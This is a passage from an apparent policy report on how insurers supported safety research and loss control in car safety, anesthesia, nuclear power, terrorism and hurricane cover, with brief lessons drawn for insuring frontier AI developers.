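Car insurers also tried to make safety equipment compulsory. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, and an insurers' association sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not properly justified its decision. Congress later required front airbags in all new cars and light trucks from the late 1990s. The federal road safety agency estimates that these airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

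For an insurer, a campaign like this has a big advantage over paying for safety measures directly. Car buyers pay for the airbags, and the rule also covers competitors' customers, so competitors can't undercut the insurers that fought for it. Trout counts lobbying for stricter rules among the ways insurers reduce losses. The institute says it does not lobby, but its board includes the heads of two insurers' trade associations and the federal affairs lead of GEICO, another large car insurer.

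Lobbying for a rule is cheap for insurers partly because other people bear the cost of the rule, so an insurer could favour a requirement that cost the public more than it saved. Even a good requirement can be badly implemented. Early airbags inflated so hard that they killed some children and small adults, and manufacturers had to redesign them.

### What malpractice insurers gave anesthesiologists

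Malpractice insurers contributed much less money to research, but they had records that researchers could get almost nowhere else. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injured patients, according to Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*. Their premiums were rising sharply, but serious accidents were so rare in any one hospital that doctors had little idea what usually caused them.

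In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists set out to collect data from malpractice insurers' files on closed claims, those that had been settled or otherwise finished. A file typically held the hospital records, statements from the staff, experts' opinions and the amount paid. *Anesthesiologists Now Offer Model of How to Improve Safety, Lower Premiums* (Hallinan 2005, Wall Street Journal) reported that most insurers hesitated, citing patients' privacy. St. Paul Fire & Marine agreed first because it had lost heavily on anesthesia. Other insurers followed, many of them owned by doctors.

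Practising anesthesiologists volunteered to travel to the insurers' offices, read the files and fill in a standard form that left out names. By 1999 they had reviewed more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers and similar organisations. Cheney, who ran the project, writes that the society provided all the funding. The insurers contributed access to their files, which cost them little. In return, the project shared its data with participating insurers that asked for it.

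The first results came quickly. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) described 432 cases. In 29 of them, the patient died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed that the breathing tube had gone into the oesophagus (the passage to the stomach) instead of the windpipe. In 18 of those 29 cases, someone had listened to both sides of the chest, a common way of checking the tube, but this had not revealed the mistake.

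Two devices could have warned them. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide that a patient breathes out. In a group of 156 cases, the reviewers judged that such monitors would have prevented 20% of the complications. Insurers had paid $13 million for those preventable complications, out of $24 million for the whole group. That gives an estimate of 54% for d, the fraction of losses that a measure would remove, compared with 2% in the earlier invented example.

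The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes accidents look easier to prevent than they were. The same caution applies to a later analysis of the project's claims, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker and colleagues, 1989), which found that the accidents reviewers thought better monitoring could prevent had cost 11 times as much as the others. Outside the project, an insurer called MMI examined its own claims. More than half of the money it had paid went to claims that alleged a failure to monitor the patient, according to *Insurer Studies, Cuts Risks* (DeBruine and Napier, 1988).

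Pooling was even more useful for accidents that hardly any doctor sees twice. Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 in which young, healthy patients had a sudden cardiac arrest under spinal anesthesia. Six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, although the staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. The researchers suspected that ordinary chest compressions sent too little blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving epinephrine early. This pattern would have been very hard to notice in one hospital's records.

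### Monitoring standards and discounts

At Harvard, the insurer started the research. CRICO, through which Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, was losing a lot of money on anesthesia claims. Its head of loss prevention asked the hospitals' anesthesia chiefs to address the causes, and CRICO gave them access to its files. Jeffrey Cooper, who served on the committee the chiefs set up, recalls in PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership* that other insurers and doctors' organisations mostly fought claims in court or lobbied for limits on payouts.

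*Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that nine anesthesia departments took part in the review. The committee decided that poor monitoring was the most important common problem and wrote minimum standards, such as regular blood pressure checks and someone always staying with the patient. It left out pulse oximetry because it expected influential older colleagues to resist, a decision that nearly split the committee. The national society included pulse oximetry in the standards it adopted in 1986 and later added capnography. Cheney claims that the closed claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time, but not that they caused these standards.

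CRICO also suggests that self-insurance can add to the incentive for research, even though the hospitals would have borne these losses anyway. One office held all their claims, so its staff could see what the claims had in common, and it employed someone to prevent losses. AI developers might likewise gain from sharing an insurer, even if each could afford to insure itself, because a pure captive would have only its owner's claims to study.

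Even with a standard in place, hospitals were reluctant to pay for the two monitors, which together cost about $10,000. Insurers helped by offering discounts, which Turpin (1990) collected state by state in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*. In 1987 a Texas insurer began giving 6% off to anesthesiologists who followed the society's standards, and by 1990 it had raised the discount to 25%. Louisiana's doctor-owned insurer went further and made pulse oximeters a condition of cover.

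In Massachusetts the discount was 20% of a $17,219 premium in 1990, or about $3,400 a year. A pair of monitors would pay for itself in about three years, although the hospital usually bought the monitors and the doctor got the discount. This form of loss control needed very little new technology. Insurers learned from the research which existing device merited a discount.

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation paid for newer ideas, and researchers used its grants to develop realistic patient simulators on which doctors could practise emergencies. CRICO later rewarded training on these simulators, and its premium is 35% lower for anesthesiologists who take part. The anesthesiologists' society launched the foundation in 1985 with $100,000 and was giving it about $400,000 a year two decades later. According to Cooper and Pierce, in *Safety Foundation Organized*, insurers had seats on its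 30-member board, and any company could join the foundation for $500. Stoelting, in *APSF History*, credits the society and "several corporate sponsors" with the early funding but does not say how much came from insurers.

Doctors were well placed to pay for this work because they bought the insurance. Lower claims would eventually reduce premiums across the specialty, even for doctors who switched insurers. Their society could therefore wait for savings that a single insurer might have lost at the next renewal. Anesthesiologists outside the society benefited without contributing, but the society already collected dues for other reasons and the project relied largely on volunteers.

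### How much safer did anesthesia become?

*Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) compared claims over accidents in the 1970s with those from the 1990s and found that the later claims were less serious.

| Share of anesthesia claims | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent, disabling injury | 64% | 41% |
| Death or brain damage | 56% | 32% |
| Caused by a breathing problem | 36% | 14% |
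| Ended in a payment | 64% | 45% |

These are shares of claims, so they could also fall because people filed more claims over minor injuries. The project couldn't calculate a patient's risk because nobody knew how many anesthetics the insured doctors had given. But the types of claims that fell do suggest that the monitors helped. Monitors should catch a misplaced tube or inadequate breathing, but they do little for a patient whose windpipe is hard to reach. Claims for the first two fell, while Cheney found that claims for difficult intubation stayed about the same. A general improvement in medicine, or a change in how often patients sue, would probably have reduced all three.

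Evidence came sooner in Massachusetts, where the state-controlled malpractice insurer had been receiving six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. After its monitoring programme began, it received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the following eleven months, one of them from faulty equipment. The numbers are small, and doctors who joined the programme early may have been more careful to begin with, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

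Estimates of the fall in anesthesia deaths vary widely. Hallinan reported a 40- to 60-fold drop, from one death in 5,000 cases to one in 200,000 to 300,000. Those figures came from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, and people have repeated them since. Stoelting claims a tenfold to twentyfold reduction in deaths and catastrophic injuries, but only for healthy patients having routine anesthetics.

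Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety: model or myth?*, checked the Institute of Medicine's claim against published studies from 1966 to 2000 and newer hospital data, and had trouble with the sourcing of the famous figure. Later work points to a much smaller improvement. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey from a teaching hospital, reports that most recent studies find fewer than one anesthesia death per 10,000 cases, a half to a third of the rate in studies from the 1980s. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* gives a current American estimate of one in 15,000, which would be a threefold improvement on one in 5,000.

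Part of the disagreement is about which patients and deaths to count. Surgeons now operate on older and sicker patients, and doctors can disagree about whether the anesthetic, the operation or the disease killed someone. A threefold improvement among all patients could be consistent with a much larger one among healthy patients. The smaller figure is safer to use when arguing from this case to AI, and it is still a very good result for a project that cost insurers so little.

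Anesthesiologists also paid lower premiums in 2005 than 20 years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. Their average premium was under $21,000, while an obstetrician might pay ten times as much. The rapid gains did not continue. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* found that the frequency of claims against anesthesiologists stayed level from 2005 to 2013. The claims programme continues, and the Anesthesia Quality Institute has overseen it since 2019.

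### Quick tests and slow claims

Fire and car insurers could test whether a product was dangerous before it caused losses. Merrill's engineers could burn a sample, and a crash test is over in a fraction of a second. AI insurers can do this too, since a tester can attack a model thousands of times in a day. It is harder to show that the test predicts real losses. Teoh and Lund could do this because so many Americans die in car crashes and the police record them. An AI insurer with a few dozen claims could not yet run a comparable study, and pooling claims with its competitors would help it more than any other step taken in these three cases.

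Anesthesia claims took much longer to reach the database, on average five years after the injury. The researchers could accept this delay because patients' windpipes do not change, so a doctor in 1986 could still learn from an accident in 1978. A claims project for AI could not work with the same delay, because the newest claims in its database at the end of 2026 would concern systems from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI insurers would have to share incident reports as they came in, before anyone had settled who was to blame, which is when their lawyers would least want them to.

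## Nuclear insurance pools and mutuals

Anesthesia insurers had slow claims, but thousands of them. Nuclear insurers have had very few large claims, and one bad accident could cost far more than they could pay. Nuclear power is therefore a closer precedent for an AI catastrophe than cars or surgery, and Trout relies on it heavily. The American pools have operated for 70 years and paid for many inspections, but there is much less evidence that insurers have funded research on safer reactors.

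### How the Price-Anderson Act created a market

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but nobody knew how much damage an accident could do. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated, at Congress's request, that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programme, put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

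Insurers had no accident record to base prices on and too few reactors to spread losses across. No single company would take the risk, so insurers formed pools that together offered $60 million of cover. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million of cover. Even so, $60 million was less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate, and electricity companies did not want to build reactors if they might have to pay the rest.

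The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this mostly by limiting what anyone could owe. Operators of large reactors had to buy as much liability cover as private insurers would sell at a reasonable price. The government added $500 million of cover, and Congress capped total liability at the resulting $560 million. The Act also channels liability to the operator, whose policy covers anyone else who might share the blame, such as the maker of a faulty pump. Victims can therefore turn to one source of money. After a severe accident, the insurers and the operator give up most of their legal defences, and victims don't have to prove anyone was careless.

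Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so one pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers the public's claims. In the 1970s Congress began to replace the government's promise with a second layer of cover, which operators pay for only after an accident. If the damage exceeds the pool's cover, every operator in the country owes a share. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

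| Cover for the public, 2025 | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | ANI's member insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | All operators, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge if a court expects a shortfall | All operators | About $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

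The total is a little over $16 billion, of which the insurers would pay about 3%. Victims might wait years for the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year toward the second layer, so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

ANI manages the business for its members (23 in 2019), each of which takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses. The pool kept selling liability insurance in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly buy it at any price. But the most cover operators could buy in 2019 was $450 million, less in real terms than the original $60 million, which was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars. Limits this low keep L small in the funding condition.

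### ANI's inspections and the Engineering Rating Factor

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) can't learn much from claims, so it employs engineers and radiation specialists to visit plants. Its *Engineering for Safety* lists their work as judging risks for pricing, recommending ways to make accidents rarer and less harmful, helping to investigate claims, and keeping the people involved informed. They also examine new types of reactor design to decide whether the pool can insure them, which an interview in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) discusses. This could influence safety early, when changing a design costs a developer far less than changing a finished plant.

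The premium depends on the type of reactor, its power, its containment building, its operating history and the people and property nearby. Size and location usually matter most, and an operator can do little about either once the plant is running. The Engineering Rating Factor adjusts the premium for performance. ANI's engineers base it on things such as radiation exposure, significant incidents and the plant's record with the regulator. In the late 1980s, it could cut a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%.

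That range would be worth $550,000 a year on the average single-reactor premium, which was $1.1 million in 2025. This is small compared with what an operator loses when a reactor stops. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) put the cost of replacing a large reactor's electricity with power from oil at about $6.65 million a week, or $950,000 a day. Moving from the worst rating to the best would save less in a year than one day's outage cost in 1981, even before adjusting for inflation. An operator that knows this will not run its plant much more carefully to get the discount.

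Trout reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's assessments and with an industry safety index, and takes this as a sign that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. ANI probably can, but the factor is calculated partly from the plant's regulatory record, so some of the correlation is to be expected. The correlation also can't show that ANI's inspections made any plant safer.

ANI's pricing was still better than the government's. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government charged for its own layer by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. A careless operator therefore paid as much as a careful one with the same reactor.

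### Three Mile Island, INPO and NEIL

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radiation. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977. The staff there caught it in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

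The insurance worked well for the neighbours. ANI and its partners provided $140 million of liability cover, and their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Some sent back what they hadn't spent. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pools had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The plant itself was a much bigger loss. It had $300 million of property cover, and estimates for the clean-up ran to about $1 billion. Yet Chernick and colleagues found that most of ANI's members hardly mentioned the accident in their 1979 annual reports. Their other catastrophe losses that year were usually five or ten times as large. A total loss on both the liability and property policies would have cost the American insurers about 4% of a year's profits. The pool had spread the risk so widely that no member had much reason to worry about reactor design.

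The operators had a lot more to lose, because one company's mistake could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Later in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect plants and tells the whole industry about mistakes and good practice. It can circulate a warning long before a court decides who was to blame.

The operators also set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which first covered the cost of buying replacement electricity during a long outage. In 1981, it paid up to $2 million a week, starting after the first 26 weeks of an outage. NEIL later took over insuring the plants themselves, which ANI stopped doing in the late 1990s.

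Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024). Since Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required operators to insure their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion, to pay for cleanup after an accident. Only NEIL sells this insurance, so an operator that left INPO would risk losing cover that the regulator requires. That risk gives INPO's inspectors much more influence over a plant than a discount of a few hundred thousand dollars.

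The members also depend on one another financially. NEIL employs its own loss-prevention engineers and may charge each member up to ten times its annual premium if money runs short, though it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. The second layer of Price-Anderson adds to this exposure, so the owner of a well-run plant in Arizona could owe a great deal of money for an accident at a badly run plant in Ohio.

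INPO has used its influence against individual managers. Trout, citing a history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO took warnings that Philadelphia Electric had ignored to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs. INPO's pressure was real, but the NRC had already shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding that operators slept on duty, so the plant was earning nothing.

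### Who paid for reactor safety research

The government paid for most of the early research. The Atomic Energy Commission and then the NRC, which took over its regulatory work in 1975, funded experiments on what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. In the LOFT series, engineers in Idaho built a small reactor and let its coolant escape to see whether the emergency cooling would work. An insurer could hardly have justified paying for such an experiment, because the results helped every reactor of the same general type.

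The government also commissioned the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full attempt to calculate the chances of different accidents. The team listed components that might fail and traced each failure to its possible consequences. This was pricing research, in the terms used for insurers, but engineers could also use it to find weak points. Since the early 1990s the NRC has recovered most of its budget from the companies it licenses, so operators have paid for much of its research.

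Operators have paid for other research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies founded in the early 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up a safety analysis centre at EPRI to work out what had gone wrong and what other plants should change. Like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, EPRI spreads the cost of research over companies that would all benefit from it, but its members run power plants rather than insure them.

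There is no sign that ANI or NEIL put significant money into upstream research. ANI paid for inspections, ratings and its own judgments of risk. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering* mentions that ANI staff take part in industry working groups, but this contributes expertise rather than research funding. NEIL's owners did fund upstream research by supporting EPRI, but they did so as operators, not through their insurer.

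This is weaker evidence against the funding condition than it first appears. ANI has the whole market for liability cover, so s is 100% and no rival can benefit from its research, but it doesn't keep most of the savings. Under a plan dating from the pool's early years, it sets aside part of each premium for claims and refunds what it hasn't needed after ten years. Operators can get back up to 75% of what they paid. With an average premium of $1.5 million at roughly 55 sites, ANI collects about $80 million a year and may eventually refund up to $60 million of it. If research prevented a $20 million claim, most of the gain would probably go to the operators as larger refunds. The insurers would gain mainly from preventing an accident large enough to use up the reserves.

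It makes sense that operators paid for the research. They own the reactors, which are worth billions, and would pay most of the $16 billion after a disaster. They could also use the results themselves, whereas ANI would have had to persuade operators to use them.

### Did insurers know the risk better than the government?

A popular argument for insurers is that they judged the danger of nuclear power far better than officials did. According to Trout, a 1981 study found that premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

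In their 1981 study, Chernick and colleagues inferred the figure of one in 400 from the prices of existing policies; no insurer gave it to them. They wanted to know what it would cost to insure the dismantling of reactors after accidents. For liability cover, they started with ANI's average premium of $380,000 per reactor and subtracted 30% for expenses, which left $266,000 for claims, nearly all of it for major accidents. They assumed that a major accident would cost ANI between $73 million and $93 million, which implies one accident in roughly 280 to 350 reactor-years.

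They then adjusted for interest and refunds and made similar calculations for property insurance. They arrived at about one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750. The range was even wider for the operators' own mutuals, because nobody could tell how much the mutuals would collect from members after an accident.

The more serious problem is that these premiums were for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, when anyone could calculate an accident rate from the record. Chernick and colleagues divided one accident by the number of years that American reactors had run and got one in 517, or one in 416 without small early reactors. The famous estimate is almost the same, so it provides very little evidence about whether insurers had foreseen the accident.

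A fairer test uses premiums from before the accident. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, made in 1973 for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. For the top part of the cover, insurers charged $1,000 per million dollars of cover, of which about $580 was available for claims. That implies one accident of that size about every 1,700 reactor-years.

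| Estimate | Based on | Kind of accident | One in how many reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, 1973 | Premiums before Three Mile Island | $40 million to $95 million of damage to the public | 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Possible chains of failures | Core melt | 20,000 |
| Chernick and colleagues, 1981 | Premiums after Three Mile Island | Large insured loss | 400 |
| Chernick and colleagues, 1981 | Accident record | Accident that closes a reactor for good | 416 or 517 |

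Wood compared the earlier premiums with the Three Mile Island accident, which led to a $25 million settlement after about 500 reactor-years. By the Reactor Safety Study's figures, an accident that costly should happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, which gives a 1.5% chance of seeing one so soon. The premiums implied one in 1,060, which gives a chance of about 38%. The insurers' estimate therefore fit the accident much better than the study's, although their prices were too low by a factor of two if one such accident every 500 reactor-years is typical.

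But a premium includes more than the insurer's estimate of the risk. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, the same price Denenberg used. That price looks more like a minimum charge than an estimate of reactor risk. The insurers may have thought a severe accident was much less likely than one in 1,700 and charged the same anyway.

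The official figure, from the Reactor Safety Study, is also hard to compare. Chernick and colleagues warned that the study covered a different set of events and did not try to estimate every accident that might wreck a plant without releasing much radiation. Its range ran from one-fifth of its central figure to five times that figure. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* observes that the study seems never to have considered some of what happened at Three Mile Island, including the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor. This is the critics' best point, but premiums didn't predict those events either.

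American reactors have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another core melt. If the risk had stayed at the estimated one in 400 per reactor-year, there should have been at least ten accidents, though perhaps not all of them meltdowns. Either the estimate was too high or reactors became much safer, and very likely both. Insurers deserve credit for their caution in charging as if a serious accident could happen when officials thought it extremely unlikely, but that isn't evidence that they could measure the risk.

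### How much of the safety gain came from insurers

Three Mile Island happened more than 20 years after the pools began. Cover was compulsory, the insurers cooperated instead of competing, and premiums already varied with the type of reactor, but those conditions alone were not enough to make operators share a warning about a valve. One accident can't prove that the insurers' work was useless, since even good inspectors miss things.

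After 1979, the NRC ordered changes to training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. At the same time, the operators created INPO and NEIL. ANI changed little, raising its limits slightly and its prices modestly. If safety improved because of something new, ANI is the least likely cause.

The NRC's evidence that its oversight works is also inconclusive. Arceneaux and colleagues cite falling ten-year trends in events that could have led to an accident, which the NRC treats as a sign of its effectiveness. Those trends could equally reflect INPO's inspections, more experienced staff, or companies' wish to keep expensive plants running. Unlike any insurer, though, the NRC can change the rules for every reactor and shut one down. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO, which seems about right.

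NEIL has a better claim than ANI to have influenced safety, because it made INPO membership hard to refuse. But that pressure depended on the NRC making the insurance compulsory. It also depended on the shared interest of a few dozen operators who ran similar reactors and had already seen one melt down. Anyone copying the arrangement for frontier AI developers would have to create that shared interest before an accident. They would also need to raise research money separately, as the nuclear industry did through EPRI and the government.

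## Terrorism and hurricane insurers after catastrophic losses

Nuclear insurers limited their cover before they sold any, because they knew one accident could ruin them. Terrorism and hurricane insurers learned how large their losses could be when they had to pay them. Both then cut back their cover, and governments took over part of the risk. Hurricane insurers also built a laboratory to study how houses fail in a storm, while terrorism insurers mostly paid for models of how much they could lose.

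### The retreat after September 11

Before September 11, 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout notes that American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks, even though these had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks did about $80 billion of damage and cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. The losses were also correlated across types of insurance that companies had treated as separate, because the same attacks led to claims for buildings, aircraft, lost business, injured workers and deaths.

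Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and insurers that could no longer pass on the risk asked state regulators to let them exclude it. Most states agreed within months. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million, so each dollar of cover cost about 276 times as much.

This affected other businesses because lenders often won't finance an office tower or an aircraft without insurance. Trout writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt", which is too strong for aviation. Insurers gave airlines about a week's notice that they would cancel most of their cover for war and terrorism damage on the ground, but governments provided replacement cover and the airlines kept flying. The evidence on construction comes largely from property owners, who wanted the government to help.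 One of their trade groups counted $15.5 billion of projects that developers had delayed or cancelled for lack of terrorism insurance.

### How the American backstop works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover. In return, the government pays part of their losses after a large attack. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance that the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the whole industry has lost more than $200 million. Its payments stop once total losses reach $100 billion.

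If an insurer collects $5 billion in these premiums and faces $3 billion in claims from an attack, it pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in total. The government pays the other $1.6 billion. Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance. After an attack, the Treasury can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of firms nowhere near the attack. Congress meant the programme to last three years but has kept renewing it, and it went more than two decades without paying a claim.

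The programme doesn't fund prevention or research, and it doesn't require anyone to install barriers or stronger windows. Since the government charges no premium, it can't offer a discount for a safer building. Insurers still have some reason to care about safety, because the largest ones can face deductibles of billions of dollars. They can also charge more for a badly protected building.

The programme does encourage pricing research. Insurers have to model scenarios to estimate what a particular attack would cost them. Trout considers this especially valuable because insurers price catastrophes fairly well once they have thought of them but fail badly otherwise. But an insurer that notices a danger may stop covering it, and Trout expects insurers to respond to catastrophic AI risk by writing new exclusions.

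Risk-modelling firms released their first terrorism models in 2002. A typical model simulates a truck bomb at each of many possible targets, calculates the damage to nearby buildings and adds up what the insurer would owe. The damage estimates are based on the physics of explosions, which engineers understand well, but estimates of the chance of an attack rely mostly on expert judgment. An insurer can use the results to avoid covering too many buildings on the same street, which protects the insurer but doesn't make the buildings safer.

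### Britain's Pool Re

In Britain, reinsurers had already stopped covering terrorism after the IRA bombed the City of London in 1992. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that sells reinsurance to its members, which insure commercial property. Each member bears losses up to a limit and pays Pool Re a premium to cover the rest. If Pool Re runs out of money, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs to pay claims, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

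Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, has never had to use its government guarantee. It paid about £600 million in claims over its first three decades, mostly for IRA bombings in the 1990s, and built up reserves of more than £6 billion. So unlike the American programme, it has its own money to spend on research before an attack.

Much of the research Pool Re has supported is about pricing. It worked with Cranfield University and the insurance broker Guy Carpenter on models of explosions and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It also paid the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to examine whether terrorists could cause physical damage by hacking, for example by making industrial equipment overheat. In 2018 it began to cover such damage. Better knowledge of a risk led it to offer more insurance, the opposite of what Trout expects from insurers that discover a catastrophic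 AI risk.

Pool Re has also done some loss control. For most of its history it charged mainly by a building's location and value, which gave owners little reason to improve security. It later offered a discount of a few percent to businesses that assessed their own security and took protective measures. It also helped the police and the Home Office set up ProtectUK, a website that gives free counter-terrorism advice to any organisation, insured or not. The site benefits the public but mostly spreads existing knowledge. Pool Re is not known for upstream research, such as developing a window that is less deadly when a bomb shatters it.

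### How insurers responded to Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on August 24, 1992, and destroyed more than 28,000 homes. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, put the insured losses at $15.5 billion. Many experts had believed even the worst American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Nine insurers failed as a direct result of the storm, and a tenth failed because it had to help pay the claims they left unpaid.

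By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew a total of 844,433 policies in Florida. Reinsurance had become expensive or impossible to buy, and Hurricane Andrew had used up much of their capital. New catastrophe models, which simulate many possible storms to estimate the damage to insured properties, also contributed to the cancellations. Some companies learned from these models that they had taken on far more risk than they could afford. Andrew made such models common across the industry, so hurricane insurers also began with research on pricing.

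Florida slowed insurers' withdrawal by law. In May 1993 it stopped them from cancelling home policies to avoid hurricane risk. From November, each insurer could drop no more than 10% of its homeowners' policies in any county and 5% of its property policies statewide in a year. Lecomte and Gahagan point out that these restrictions also discouraged new insurers from coming to Florida, since they might not be able to leave.

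The state also took on some of the risk. An insurer of last resort covered people private companies refused, and had 937,000 home policies at its peak in 1996. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund (Cat Fund) collects premiums from home insurers and reimburses part of their losses after a major storm. The Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate* (2000) estimated that a repeat of Andrew would cause $14.8 billion in residential losses, of which the Cat Fund would pay about $10 billion.

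The biggest insurers stayed in Florida but covered less. State Farm and Allstate had about half of the state's property insurance market when Hurricane Andrew struck. By 2000 they insured about a quarter of its residential hurricane risk, through new subsidiaries that shielded their parent companies' capital. Ten years after the storm, Allstate still sold no new policies in some counties, mostly coastal ones, according to UPI (2002).

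### The insurers' storm laboratory

Insurers founded what is now the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS) in 1977, 15 years before Hurricane Andrew, to coordinate property insurance plans. According to IBHS's *Our Story*, it moved towards preventing damage as losses from natural hazards grew, and this had become its main purpose by the 1990s. Andrew probably strengthened the case for this work, because investigators found that builders had made the losses worse by ignoring parts of the building code. But Andrew was not the only reason for the work, as IBHS announced its large research centre only in 2008, after several destructive hurricanes in 2004 and 2005.

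The centre opened in South Carolina in 2010 and cost $40 million. Claims Journal's *Insurance Industry Unveils Massive $40 Million Disaster Research Center* (2010) describes a demonstration in which engineers put two full-size houses, one ordinary and one more strongly built, in front of 105 fans that produced winds of more than 90 miles an hour. The ordinary house collapsed towards the end of the 15-minute test, while the stronger one had hardly any damage. As with a crash test, engineers can see which part fails first, change it and test again.

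Insurers and reinsurers pay for nearly all of this. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Insurance Institute For Business & Home Safety* show IBHS's revenue grew from $7.5 million in 2011 to $24.2 million in 2023. Contributions supplied 93% of the 2023 revenue. IBHS spent $20.2 million that year, including publicity and administration. Its members sell nearly 80% of U.S. home insurance but only half of U.S. commercial property insurance, according to IBHS (2026). Insurers outside the institute benefit from stronger buildings without paying, and IBHS says all property insurers should contribute.

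IBHS spends little compared with what insurers lose to natural disasters. Claims Journal reported that these disasters had led to more than $26 billion of American insurance claims in a single year. Reducing claims of that size by less than 0.1% would save enough to cover IBHS's 2023 spending.

### The FORTIFIED standard

IBHS turned its research into a voluntary building standard called FORTIFIED. The standard concentrates on the roof because roof damage appears in 70% to 90% of homeowners' claims after catastrophes (Newman, 2025, *Examining Insurance Markets and the Role of Mitigation Policies*). Wind gets under the edge of a roof and peels off the shingles. Rain then runs through the gaps between the wooden panels underneath and ruins the rooms below, so a house can need expensive repairs even though its walls are intact.

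The basic level, FORTIFIED Roof, requires stronger edges, more and better nails, and a seal over the gaps between the panels. The seal keeps most of the rain out even if the shingles blow away. Silver adds protection for windows, doors and garage doors. Gold also ties the roof to the walls and the walls to the foundation, so that the wind can't easily pull the house apart. An independent evaluator checks the work before IBHS certifies the house.

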